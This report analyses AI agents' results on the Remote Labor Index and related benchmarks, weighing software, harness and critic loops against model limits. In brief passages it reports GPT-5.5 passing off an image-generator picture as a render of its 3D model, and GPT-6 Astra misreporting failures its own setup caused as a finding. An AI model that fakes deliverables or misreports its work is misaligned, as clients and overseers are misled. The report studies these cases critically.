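Only Gemini improved in both cases. The researchers explain that an agent can use a rendering to compare features with a drawing but not to confirm exact depths and angles, and that looking at one sometimes led to unnecessary changes. Their grading scripts check exact dimensions. Seeing the work probably matters more for an animation, where the client mostly cares how the result looks.

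Commands that read exact values gave a clearer benefit. Wu and colleagues built their own command sets and then told DeepSeek V4 Flash not to use the commands that inspect a file's current state. Its score fell from 72.3% to 60.3% overall and from 63.2% to 32.9% on spreadsheets. In one Blender task, the agent had to turn a chair to face a table. With the inspection commands, it read the chair's starting angle and turned it correctly. Without them, it rotated the chair by 180 degrees, received a message that the command had worked, and left the chair facing the wrong way.

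Telling agents more about their tools helped little. Wu and colleagues gave four models the official manuals, and three of them did slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues rewrote 176 tasks with step-by-step directions to the right menus. This made GPT-5.4 about 20% faster but raised its score only from 59.7% to 60.2%, so finding the right menus doesn't seem to have been its main problem.

Large tool sets can lower scores. Jia and colleagues normally showed the model only the functions for the program in use. When they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all 158 functions, its score fell from 20.5% to 15.5% under a 15-step limit. They report this result for only one model, from 2025. Shuffling the order of the functions raised its score by 2.2 points, so some of the five-point drop could be due to chance.

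How the harness presents tools may matter more than how many it offers. Wu and colleagues' method can produce thousands of commands for a program, but it groups them by the objects they affect, and the agent looks up only the ones it needs. DeepSeek scored slightly higher with these commands than with the programs' own interfaces (72.3% against 68.5%) and used about a quarter as many tokens.

### A client wants a layered Photoshop file

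A client might order a poster as a native Photoshop file, with the photograph, logo and editable headline text on separate layers. An image that looks right but lacks those layers or the editable text would not meet the order.

Photoshop is the obvious choice, but an agent on RLI's Linux desktop couldn't use it, however skilled it was, because Photoshop doesn't run there. On a Windows machine with a licensed copy, the agent could click through the menus or write scripts, since closed-source software can also have documented programming interfaces (*Advances in Agentic Computer Graphics*, 2026). Any remaining failure would be harder to blame on access. When Gao and colleagues supplied professional programs, the best model still scored only 45.1 out of 100 on computer-aided design.

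A free substitute such as GIMP can save layered Photoshop files, but because of the program's limitations, it may turn a headline into pixels that can't be edited as text. If the agent merges the layers before saving, or never reopens the file to check it, the problem is the agent's skill. FreeCAD has a similar limitation when a client wants a SolidWorks part. It can model the shape and export it in a neutral format, but the client loses the editable history of how the designer built it.

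Agents can use these free programs reasonably well. Given three attempts at each task, DeepSeek V4 Flash passed 67.6% of Wu and colleagues' GIMP tasks and 96.8% of their FreeCAD tasks, working through the programs' own interfaces. But paid projects are probably much longer than these tasks.

An agent with no suitable program could write the file directly with a script. It would need a library that supports the format, or permission to download one, and enough knowledge to keep the text editable. Without Photoshop, it also couldn't check that the file opens properly there, so even a skilled attempt might deliver a broken file. It is safer for the script to run the real program in the background. *CLI-Anything* does this with Blender by turning the model's commands into a Python script that Blender runs without opening a window. The harness then checks that an output file exists. Blender handles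 its own file format, so the model doesn't need to produce it directly.

An ordinary image generator returns a picture without layers. Submitting that picture is a failure of tool access if the agent had no other image tool, but a bad choice by the agent if GIMP was available.

Much of the difficulty here comes from the client's insistence on one file format. Gao and colleagues posed four engineering problems in two versions. In the first, the task prescribed the programs and the files to pass between them, and all 28 attempts failed. In the second, agents started on a computer with no engineering software and could install whatever they liked, and 13 of 28 attempts succeeded. The grading was also more lenient in the second version, because it checked only the final design. Even so, agents can evidently work around missing software when they can choose their own, and a client who needs a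 Photoshop or SolidWorks file limits that choice.

No published study appears to have compared the same agents' results on paid projects with and without the professional's own commercial software, which is the experiment the tool-access explanation most needs. Gao and colleagues' test included some commercial software, such as the digital sculpting program ZBrush, but experts wrote the tasks specifically for it. *Agents' Last Exam* comes closer, since it installs professional software for tasks based on finished projects, but it kept that software available in all its harness comparisons. A direct test would run one model twice on the RLI projects that call for Photoshop or Autodesk files, once with free Linux programs and once with the commercial ones, and keep the harness, time limit and instructions the same.

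## What changed on paid projects once agents had better setups?

RLI's organisers haven't published a comparison like that, but they improved the setup in stages as newer models came out. They first added software and lengthened the sessions, and scores barely changed. In July 2026 they tested stronger models in a much fuller setup, and the top score rose sharply.

| Agent | Setup | Projects passed, of 240 | Automation rate | 95% interval |
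|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | Finished product, 2025 | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2–5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | More software, longer sessions | 9 | 3.75% | 2.0–7.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Cowork | 10 | 4.17% | 2.3–7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 setup, $50 budget | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8–10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 setup, $50 budget | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5–12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 setup, $150 budget | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8–21.0% |
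| Claude Fable 5.1 | Not stated | 43 | 17.9% | 13.6–23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Not stated | 50 | 20.8% | 16.2–26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not stated | 51 | 21.3% | 16.5–26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 99 | 41.3% | 35.2–47.6% |

The last four scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for that model. Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals for the automation rate, so the intervals here use Wilson's method. The project counts are calculated from the percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of projects out of 240.

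### More software and longer sessions

The first upgrade addressed the complaint that agents lacked software and time. According to Brand and Burnham, the organisers had added software and extended the time limit before testing Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 passed nine projects, compared with six for Manus and five for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the original tests.

This result suggests that few of the 2025 failures happened only because agents lacked software or ran out of time. If Opus 4.5 was at least as capable as the earlier models, it should have passed every such project once those obstacles were removed. It passed only nine projects in total, and it would probably have passed some of those anyway. Even at the top of the confidence interval, there would be only about 17 such projects, so well over 200 failures must have had some other cause as well.

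Missing software alone therefore does not explain the low scores, though it may have contributed. Many projects require both the skill and the software, so software that added little to Opus 4.5's score could still have been essential to Fable 5's.

The upgrade may also have been incomplete. In July 2026, Scale Labs still described only the 2025 setups on its leaderboard and did not list the added programs or the new time limit. If Opus 4.5 lacked the right program for many projects, the bound of 17 is too low. There is also no published score for Opus 4.5 in the old setup, so the upgrade could account for several of its nine passes or for none.

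Opus 4.6 then passed ten projects in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent product for general computer work. The RLI team had expected harnesses built around particular models to do better, but Cowork gained only one project, even with a newer model. This is evidence against the harness being the main obstacle for models of this generation, although Cowork may have been a poor harness for animation and 3D work in particular.

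Smaller changes in this period had small effects. Three successive versions of Manus passed six, six and seven projects. GPT-5.2 passed five at its default reasoning effort and six at medium effort. That comparison is close to an ablation, but a difference of one project could easily be luck.

### The July 2026 setup

For the next round, the Center for AI Safety changed almost everything at once:

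| | Linux desktop, 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Built by Scale AI | Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's |
| Control of the computer | Typed commands, mouse and keyboard | The same |
| Software | Little relevant software installed | Over 30 professional applications |
| Time limit | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| Graphics processor | None reported | One Nvidia A100 when a project needs it |
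| Cap on model fees | $30 per project | $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 |
| Review of the work | An instruction to check screenshots, for Sonnet 4.5 only | A separate critic agent |

The applications included Blender, FreeCAD and OpenSCAD for 3D work and engineering design, GIMP and Inkscape for images, Kdenlive for video, and Audacity and MuseScore for audio. Even the ten hours of rendering in the earbud example would now fit within the time limit. The programs the organisers name all run on Linux, though, so agents still had the same difficulty when a client insisted on a file made in Photoshop or Autodesk's software.

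The Center for AI Safety chose Claude Code and Codex because developers already use them for real work, and changed them only slightly, mainly by adding a tool for taking screenshots, clicking and typing. It also ran every model at high reasoning effort. These choices address most of Brand and Burnham's objections to the first tests.

A higher spending cap would have done little by itself, since no run in 2025 reached the $30 cap. The longer time limit lets an agent keep working, but the agent also needs a reason to do so, which the critic provides.

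### How the worker-critic loop works

The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to be too optimistic about their own work and seldom examine it critically. In a worker-critic loop, a second agent does the examining. One RLI project asks for a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover that the client supplies. The loop would handle it roughly like this:

1. The worker reads the brief, makes the animation, adds the voiceover and exports a video.
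2. The critic opens the video, takes screenshots and checks them against the brief, as a demanding client would.
3. If it finds a fault, such as a missing scene or a picture that doesn't match the narration, the critic sends the work back with its objections.
4. The worker revises the video and the critic inspects it again.
5. The cycle ends when the critic is satisfied or the project reaches its budget. Human judges then assess the result.

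A loop like this should be good at catching omissions and broken files, both common in the 2025 tests, because a critic can find many of them by opening the folder and comparing it with the brief. Poor quality is harder to fix, because the critic's feedback helps only if the worker is able to do better.

The loop may therefore help strong models more than weak ones. In an invented example, suppose a model's first drafts pass on 5 projects out of 100, the critic finds faults in 60 of the other 95, and the model can repair 10% of those 60. The loop adds six passes. With the same critic, a weaker model that can repair only 2% would gain about one.

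A pass with the loop is still some evidence of the model's ability, since the critic reviews the work but doesn't produce it. But if the critic were a much stronger model, its feedback could be so detailed that the score would partly measure the critic. The Center for AI Safety doesn't name the critic model. If each model reviews its own work, using a better model improves both the worker and the critic.

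The organisers report that the loop improves results and makes extra spending worthwhile. They give no score for runs without the loop, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

Their experiment with an automated judge suggests how often an AI critic might approve bad work. The judge was an agent that opened both deliverables in real applications, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The Center for AI Safety set its threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier agents matched the human judges' 3.3%. On the newer models, the two kinds of judge disagreed badly:

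| Model | Passed by human judges | Passed by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 projects (6.3%) | 43 projects (17.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 projects (8.3%) | 45 projects (18.8%) |

The automated judge must have accepted at least 28 of GPT-5.5's deliverables that people rejected. A critic that missed similar flaws would end the loop too early on many projects. In one case, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a render of its 3D model, and the fake was still in the deliverable after the loop finished.

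The organisers attribute the judge's errors to agents' weak skills with professional software. The revision loop may be another cause. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 revised their work until an AI reviewer approved it or the money ran out, which would tend to remove the faults that AI reviewers notice and leave the ones they miss. The earlier agents' deliverables predate the July setup, so the models and the setup changed together and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

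### Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in the same setup

The best evidence from July on the effect of the model is that Fable 5 passed 38 projects while Opus 4.8 passed 20. Both used Claude Code on the same kind of desktop, with the same applications, time limit and critic loop. The 95% interval for the difference in pass rates is 1.7 to 13.4 percentage points.

As with GPT-5's two scores, the published totals don't allow a paired test, but the result is unlikely to be luck. In the case least favourable to Fable 5, the two models passed entirely different projects, 38 for Fable 5 and 20 for the other model. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven less than 3% of the time.

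The comparison's weak point is that Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while Opus 4.8 had $50. The Center for AI Safety explains that Fable 5's tokens cost more, so it needed a larger budget to finish most projects without reaching the cap. But unless its tokens cost at least three times as much, Fable 5 could use more of them than Opus 4.8. At twice the price, it could use 50% more, which might allow several more rounds of revision.

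A larger budget can help only on projects where the smaller one ran out. The organisers chose the caps so that agents wouldn't reach them on too many projects, but they don't report how often that happened. Suppose Opus 4.8 ran out of money on 24 projects, a tenth of the total. To close the gap, it would then have had to pass 18 of those 24 with more money, even though it passed only 20 of all 240. The budget could explain some of Fable 5's lead, but probably not most of it.

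GPT-5.5 had the same $50 budget as Opus 4.8 and passed five fewer projects, but it ran in Codex instead of Claude Code. A gap that small could come from the model, the harness or chance.

### Why some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%

*Import AI 464* (Clark, 2026) reported in early July that Fable 5 scored 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, attributes the difference to US export controls, which interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. A score of 16.1% on 218 projects is 35 passes.

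The organisers said that the 22 missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. If Fable 5 had failed all of them, it would have scored 35 out of 240, or 14.6%, still well ahead of Opus 4.8. Its final score of 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes, so it apparently passed three of the 22. That is about the same rate as on the first 218, and the correction does not change the comparison between models.

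### How much of July's rise came from the setup?

Between Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork and Fable 5 in the July setup, the top score rose by 28 projects. Splitting this gain requires two more results, one for Opus 4.6 in the July setup and one for Fable 5 in Cowork. Neither score has appeared. It is still possible to put limits on them by assuming that the newer models were at least as good as Opus 4.6 in either setup, and that the July setup was at least as good as Cowork for either model:

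| | Claude Cowork | July 2026 setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | Between 10 and 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Between 10 and 38 | 38 |

Opus 4.8 passed 20 projects in the July setup. If the older Opus 4.6 could do no better than that, the setup alone would have added at most ten projects to its score.

There is no similar limit on how many projects Fable 5 could have passed in Cowork. The number could be nearly 38, which would mean the new setup hardly mattered, or only ten, which would mean the new model needed the new setup to show any improvement. Averaging over the two orders, as in the earlier two-by-two example, attributes 9 to 28 of the extra projects to the model and 0 to 19 to the setup.

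These limits ignore chance and the unequal budgets, so they are less precise than they look. They still rule out the view that the setup was the whole problem and that the models of early 2026 could already do the work under better conditions. A large interaction between model and setup remains possible and seems likely, since a 24-hour session and a demanding critic help more when the model can make use of them.

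### From 17.9% to 41.3%

The latest jump is much larger. Fable 5.2 passed 99 RLI projects, and Fable 5.1 passed 43. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 15 to 31 points, so chance can't explain it. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra were only one project apart. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the new model on 9 November, and Hinchcliffe took the RLI figures from the company's comparison with other models.

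If all four models ran in the same setup, this is the clearest effect of changing the model that RLI has measured. But Anthropic puts the details of its evaluations in a separate system card and doesn't give the harness, budget or judges for RLI alongside the scores. The Fable 5.1 score could come from an earlier run with a different budget or harness version.

Reasoning effort doesn't explain the lead. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, one level below the setting it used for that model on a coding test, and generally ran the other models at the highest effort available. Fable 5.2's lower price might have helped slightly. Its tokens cost $8 per million for input and $40 for output, down from $10 and $50 for Fable 5.1, so the same budget would buy 25% more tokens. The extra tokens would help only on projects that would otherwise have reached the budget cap, and they seem unlikely to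 have more than doubled the score.

Other tests also suggest that the model itself improved. On Chartography, which tests chart reading without tools, Fable 5.2 scored 73.4% and Fable 5.1 scored 44.8%. A better set of applications can't have caused that gain. Better vision should help an agent check a floor plan or an animation, but GPT-6 Astra scored 71.0% on the same test and passed only half as many RLI projects as Fable 5.2, so reading images well isn't enough.

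Anthropic also describes Fable 5.2 as a model that questions and verifies its own work and directs other agents to improve results in a loop. If it does this unprompted, the model itself now does part of the work that the harness's critic did in the July setup, and a critic loop might raise its score less than it raised Opus 4.8's.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, argues that the jump in the RLI score alone establishes that Fable 5.2 can handle tasks that were previously impossible. That is plausible, but the score alone can't establish it unless the models were compared using the same setup. He also notes that Fable 5.2 gained little over Opus 5.5 on some other tests. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Opus 5.5 had the higher Elo rating, 1800 to 1785. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of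 six models met the standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

### Who judged the November runs?

In July, the automated judge passed two to three times as many projects as human judges did. If a similar judge had produced the November scores, with errors of the same size, human judges would have scored Fable 5.2 at only about 14% to 18%.

People probably did the judging. Scale Labs ran the manual evaluations in July, and the organisers keep 230 of the 240 projects private. All four November percentages match whole numbers of projects out of 240, but 17.9% and 20.8% match none out of 230, and none of the four could come from the 10 public projects alone. This suggests that the organisers gave access to the full set or ran the tests themselves. Anthropic labels its robotics result as run internally but doesn't label the RLI result that way.

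The scores also fit human judging better. Corrected for errors as large as July's, Fable 5.1's 17.9% would fall to between 6% and 8%, about half of what human judges gave the older Fable 5. A new version of a model is unlikely to be that much worse at freelance work than the last one. Still, this is only indirect evidence of who judged the work.

### The runs that are missing

For the whole period from launch to November, the two-by-two table has only two entries:

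| | 2025 setups | November 2026 setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent of 2025 | 2.5% | No result |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | No result | 41.3% |

The reasoning used for July gives a rough limit for the top-right cell. If the November runs used the July setup, a 2025 model such as Sonnet 4.5 would presumably have scored no higher than Opus 4.8's 8.3%. If the setup had improved since July and all four November models shared it, the limit would be Fable 5.1's 17.9%. Either way, a 2025 model given only a better setup would have scored far below 41.3%.

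The bottom-left cell, Fable 5.2 on the original desktop, is hard to predict. The model might install its own software, work quickly and pass many projects in an hour, or it might run out of time on most of the animation and 3D work. Without that run, nobody can tell whether the rise required the better setup.

Measuring the critic loop's effect requires a separate run with the same model, applications, time limit and budget but no critic. Fable 5.2 would be a good choice because its score has room to rise or fall. The worker could use the money saved on reviews for a longer first attempt, which would slightly complicate the result.

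None of these experiments would be very expensive for AI research. Running Opus 4.6 on all 240 projects with a $50 cap per project would cost at most $12,000 in model fees, and the human judges would need about 137 hours. The automated judge would save those hours, and it ranked the models in roughly the same order as the human judges did (rank correlation 0.90). But it would be a poor choice for testing the critic loop, because work that one AI reviewer has already approved may look better to another AI reviewer than it does to a client.

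## Which failures remain when the tools are available?

In July 2026, Fable 5 failed 202 of RLI's 240 projects even though it had Blender, a fast graphics processor, up to 24 hours per project and a critic to review its work. Missing software and short sessions can explain far fewer of these failures than of those in 2025, so the 2026 failures are more useful for identifying model limits.

### A ring and a bathroom

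Alongside the July scores, the Center for AI Safety showed what Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 delivered on three projects. It judged that none of Fable 5's deliverables would pass as finished work.

In one project, the client wanted a new version of an existing engagement ring, with a marquise stone (a long oval with pointed ends) in place of the emerald-cut one. The agent had to deliver a 3D model and photorealistic renders in rose and yellow gold, working from a reference photo and a table of specifications. Fable 5's ring was much better than anything earlier agents had made, but up close, the prongs holding the stone were crude and rounded.

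More software would probably not have fixed the prongs. Blender, FreeCAD and OpenSCAD were all installed, and a competent freelancer can model a good prong in any of them. Ready-made settings from specialist jewellery programs would have made the job easier, but they weren't necessary. Jewellers often protect the points of a marquise stone with V-shaped prongs. Fable 5 may have lacked this information, or it may have had it and not inspected its work closely.

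The critic had either approved the ring or kept objecting until the money ran out. A stricter harness could require it to zoom in on every part and compare each one with the client's photo, which might reveal that the prongs were crude. Fable 5 would then have to model better ones, and nobody knows whether it could. Testers could easily check by telling it that the prongs look crude and letting it try again. The result would show whether the weakness was in noticing the fault or in modelling.

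In the second case, the apartment project, the client supplied a scanned property plan, site photos and measurements. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a malformed, untextured set of rough shapes.

Missing software can't explain that 3D model either, since GPT-5.5 had the same 3D programs as the other two agents. Without the image generator, the agent might even have produced a more honest result, because it would have had to render its own model or leave the picture out.

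A stricter harness could easily catch this fake by rendering the 3D file itself and rejecting the deliverable if the submitted picture showed a different room. But the client would still have a malformed 3D model. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 built more detailed 3D models on the same kind of machine, so the test environment allowed better work. GPT-5.5 ran in Codex and the other two in Claude Code, but that difference seems unlikely to explain the malformed bathroom. The bathroom is therefore stronger evidence of a model limit than the ring is.

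The organisers chose these examples, and each shows a single attempt, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are. They are also from July. Fable 5.2 has since passed 99 projects, which must include some that Fable 5 failed with the same kinds of program available.

### Tests on Epoch AI's own work

Office work needs less specialised software than jewellery design, so missing tools are a less plausible explanation for agents' failures. Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work. In February 2026, its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand some of his tasks to agents, which failed all of them. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported a larger test in *We tried to automate Epoch*. Burnham had co-written the critique of RLI's setup, so he knew how a poor setup could spoil the results.

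Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a test in which six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model received roughly the context that a new employee would get, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

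Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the top score, with work that met 65% of the items on the rubric for human employees. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't put AI 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier items. They say Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

The leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to infer a pattern from examples or decide what mattered. Given many examples of Epoch's graphics, Fable 5.1 still produced a chart too crowded to read easily, while a staff designer made a simple one. The models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

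In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models with a token budget so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, though its own setup had caused them. It had chosen the budget, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem.

Hong and colleagues don't blame any of the failures they describe on missing access. However, the models couldn't show anyone a draft, and that restriction may have mattered. If a new employee made a crowded chart, someone would point it out and the employee would simplify it. Fable 5.1 might well have done the same with that feedback.

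The choice of tasks also affects the score. The researchers dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that models can do, models will always look weak on the ones that remain.

In November, Hong tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. They included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch's standard may be stricter than RLI's, which is whether a reasonable client would accept the work. Epoch's staff also have specific preferences for their charts, and a freelance client might be less particular.

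Agents have also failed on other office tests when they had the necessary files. AA-Briefcase gives them thousands of documents, such as emails, Slack threads and meeting transcripts, and asks for complex deliverables. Artificial Analysis (2026), the company that runs it, reported in June that Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. That figure understates the quality of the work, because an agent that met each of 20 criteria 85% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 20 only 4% of the time. However, no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks, which is harder to attribute to strict grading.

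An agent's answer can be correct but omit something that could lose the client money. In an example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that she would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains either way. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which matters if the sale is delayed. The agent had the dates and needed no further software. A harness instruction to list relevant deadlines might have fixed this, but someone would have had to think of including it. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing where models fall short.

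### Is visual perception the limit?

A person who looked at the prongs or the crowded chart would see the fault, so poor vision is an obvious possible cause. The Lowdown Blog (2026) attributed many of RLI's early failures to weak visual understanding and a lack of long-term memory. Memory across jobs should matter less on RLI because each project is separate, but vision matters in most of them.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers grouped the questions into families of four close variants. They asked each question in a single turn, without tools or an agent harness, so that the results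 would reflect the model.

In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They all scored 100% when one correct answer in four tries was enough, but averaged 85.8% when every try had to be correct. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent, with 92.4%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

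The 73% depends partly on which questions the researchers wrote. They kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. Giving models more time to reason is one of the simplest ways to improve a setup, but it helped little with visual questions, far less than with text and symbols. If a model has misread the picture, it presumably reasons for longer from the wrong description.

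Even so, the best models could answer correctly at least some of the time, so the exam shows that they are unreliable at seeing these things rather than unable to see them. That can be enough to ruin a project. If a floor plan depends on 20 visual judgments and the model gets each one right 97% of the time, it will get all 20 right only 54% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

The best models also fail most questions on some other tests. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) has 85 problems that require looking repeatedly at different parts of an image, for example to count separate regions. In July, the best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. Three people averaged 96.1%, so unclear images can't explain the models' failures.

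*HumanSightBench* (2026) reports that every model tested failed the same 61.8% of counting questions, 37.2% of text-reading questions and 24.6% of contour-recognition questions. The researchers argue that shared failures are better evidence of a common limit than mistakes made by one model or one developer's models. That is reasonable, but models can also fail together because a question is ambiguous or because the test shrinks every image. Like harness faults, test faults that affect every model equally produce the same results as a weakness the models share.

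*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed answers from 24 models to questions about what is going on in an image. It attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring what the image implies but does not show, and 5% to abstract reasoning. When at least five models failed the same task, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason, so the errors are less likely to have been random slips.

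But models don't see everything badly. *FlowBench* (2026) tested people and models on judging distances and positions in real photographs:

| Type of question | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, such as which object is closer | 87.2% | 94.2% | 89.5% |
| Thresholds, such as whether an object is within a set distance | 71.3% | 85.6% | 80.6% |

Both models beat people on both types of question, even at low reasoning effort. People did better than the untrained base models on simulated scenes, and they answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough. The results are still hard to reconcile with a general claim that models can't see.

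The results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 also give reason to doubt that vision alone explains the failures on RLI. Fable 5 solved only 3.5% of the problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*, a third as many as GPT-5.5, but passed more than twice as many RLI projects. If the visual skills this exam tests were the main obstacle to paid work, GPT-5.5 should have done better than Fable 5 on RLI. Fable 5 had a larger budget and a different harness on RLI, but those differences probably don't explain the whole reversal. Visual weaknesses seem to be specific, with counting and tracing among the worst, so they should matter most in projects that depend on those skills, such as technical drawings.

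### Can agents tell when their own work is bad?

An agent that makes a crude prong can still deliver a good ring if it notices the fault and keeps working. The best evidence that agents often miss such faults comes from RLI's automated judge. The judge was calibrated to match the human pass rate of about 3% on four earlier agents, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's deliverables, while people passed 6.25%. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar overestimates, roughly threefold for GPT-5.5 and 2.5-fold for Opus 4.8.

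The judge's pass rate on earlier agents' work matched the human rate, but that didn't show it could recognise good work. People had passed about 32 of those agents' 960 deliverables, and a judge that approved 32 bad ones would have had the same pass rate. At least 28 of the judge's 43 approvals of GPT-5.5's work were wrong, so a client who relied on them would have received mostly bad work.

The judge also had an easier job than an agent checking its own work, because it could compare each deliverable with the professional's version. An agent has only the brief and the client's files, so its own checks might be even less reliable than the judge's, unless having done the work helps it find the faults.

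The organisers blame the judge's weak computer use. Catching GPT-5.5's fake render, for example, required opening the 3D project and inspecting the shapes. They also note that OpenAI's automated grader for GDPval agreed with experts only about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other. The two results aren't directly comparable, but they fit the idea that AI judges do better with office documents than with 3D scenes.

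If so, checking should improve as models get better at using software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Repeating the judge experiment with Astra would show whether it also approves fewer bad deliverables.

Trouble with software can't be the whole explanation, though. Astra also misjudged its own experiment at Epoch, and noticing that its token budget was too low didn't require a graphical program.

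### When the harness covers for the model

People who blame the setup can reply that the harness could make up for each of these weaknesses. A critic can look for mistakes the model overlooks, a better viewer can help a model that misreads images, and a model that succeeds only some of the time can try again.

**A critic** helps only if it notices faults that the worker missed. A second copy of the same model may overlook the same ones, and so may a different model, since models in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* often failed for the same reason. The July failures happened despite a critic, so a basic one isn't enough. A critic could do better if the harness gave it checks that don't depend on its vision, such as rendering the bathroom file again or confirming that every requested file exists.

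**A better viewer.** Kelly and colleagues excluded tools, so their results don't show how an agent would perform with them. An agent that can run code could enlarge each letter of the neon sign and read its colour from the image data. A short image-processing script can also count the separate regions in a clean drawing, a task that most models failed in *An Exam for Active Observers*. Commands that read exact values helped agents considerably in Wu and colleagues' experiments, but a tool for viewing renderings helped only one of the three models that Gao and colleagues tested. A measurement tool is less useful for the prongs, because no single number shows that a prong looks cheap.

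Repeating a task and taking the majority answer works well for short answers if the errors are independent. A model that is right 97% of the time would be right 99.7% of the time with three attempts. But voting doesn't help if the model misreads the same letter every time. It is also of little use for a ring, because three attempts produce three different rings and someone has to choose the best. An AI judge as unreliable as RLI's may not choose the best one for the client.

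More attempts could also help if the agent learned from earlier ones. Epoch AI tested this by having models repeatedly play a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reported little evidence that the models improved with experience. A harness can save notes from one attempt to the next, but the model still has to write useful notes and act on them.

If one of these remedies works, the original weakness wasn't a model limit under the definition used here, because the failure disappeared in a reasonable setup. The definition can seem too generous, since a model that needs a script to count the regions in a drawing still can't count them by looking, and the weakness will return in the next project that doesn't suit the script. The remedy may also require a lot of extra tokens and time.

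On the other hand, jewellers use magnifying glasses and writers have editors, and we don't usually say they lack the skill. It seems best to call this a weakness of the model, and to call it a limit only if reasonable setups fail to compensate for it. The weakness is still worth recording because it shows which harness features the agent depends on.

A remedy should also work on projects that its designer hasn't seen. A rule that every render must come from the delivered 3D file would apply to any architecture project. An instruction to put V-shaped prongs on a marquise stone fixes one ring, and most of the skill comes from the person who wrote it. Long checklists for a whole trade, such as jewellery design, fall between the two. They could be very useful to a company that sells rings but would be weaker evidence of what the model itself can do.

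By this standard, few of the failures described above have been shown to be limits of the model. GPT-5.5's malformed bathroom is a good candidate because the model had a critic, a full set of programs and a long session, but the organisers report only one attempt. Astra's misread experiment is a weaker candidate because a reviewer might have corrected it by asking why 22% of the runs had returned nothing.

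### Why longer projects weren't harder

The length of the projects that agents fail is also evidence of why they fail. Many researchers summarise a model's ability as a "time horizon", the length of task it can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. The Center for AI Safety found that this measure didn't work for the July results, because success rates were the same or slightly higher on projects that had taken the professionals longer.

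This counts against some of the explanations based on the setup. If agents had mostly failed because they ran out of time, money or room in the context window, they should have done worse on longer projects, which tend to require more files and steps. It also counts against the idea that models make small mistakes at a steady rate until one ruins the job, because then a model that passed half of the 10-hour projects would pass only a quarter of the 20-hour ones.

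However, the flat line isn't evidence against missing software as a cause of failure. A missing program or a missing skill can spoil a two-hour job as easily as a 50-hour one, so the line doesn't show which one is responsible.

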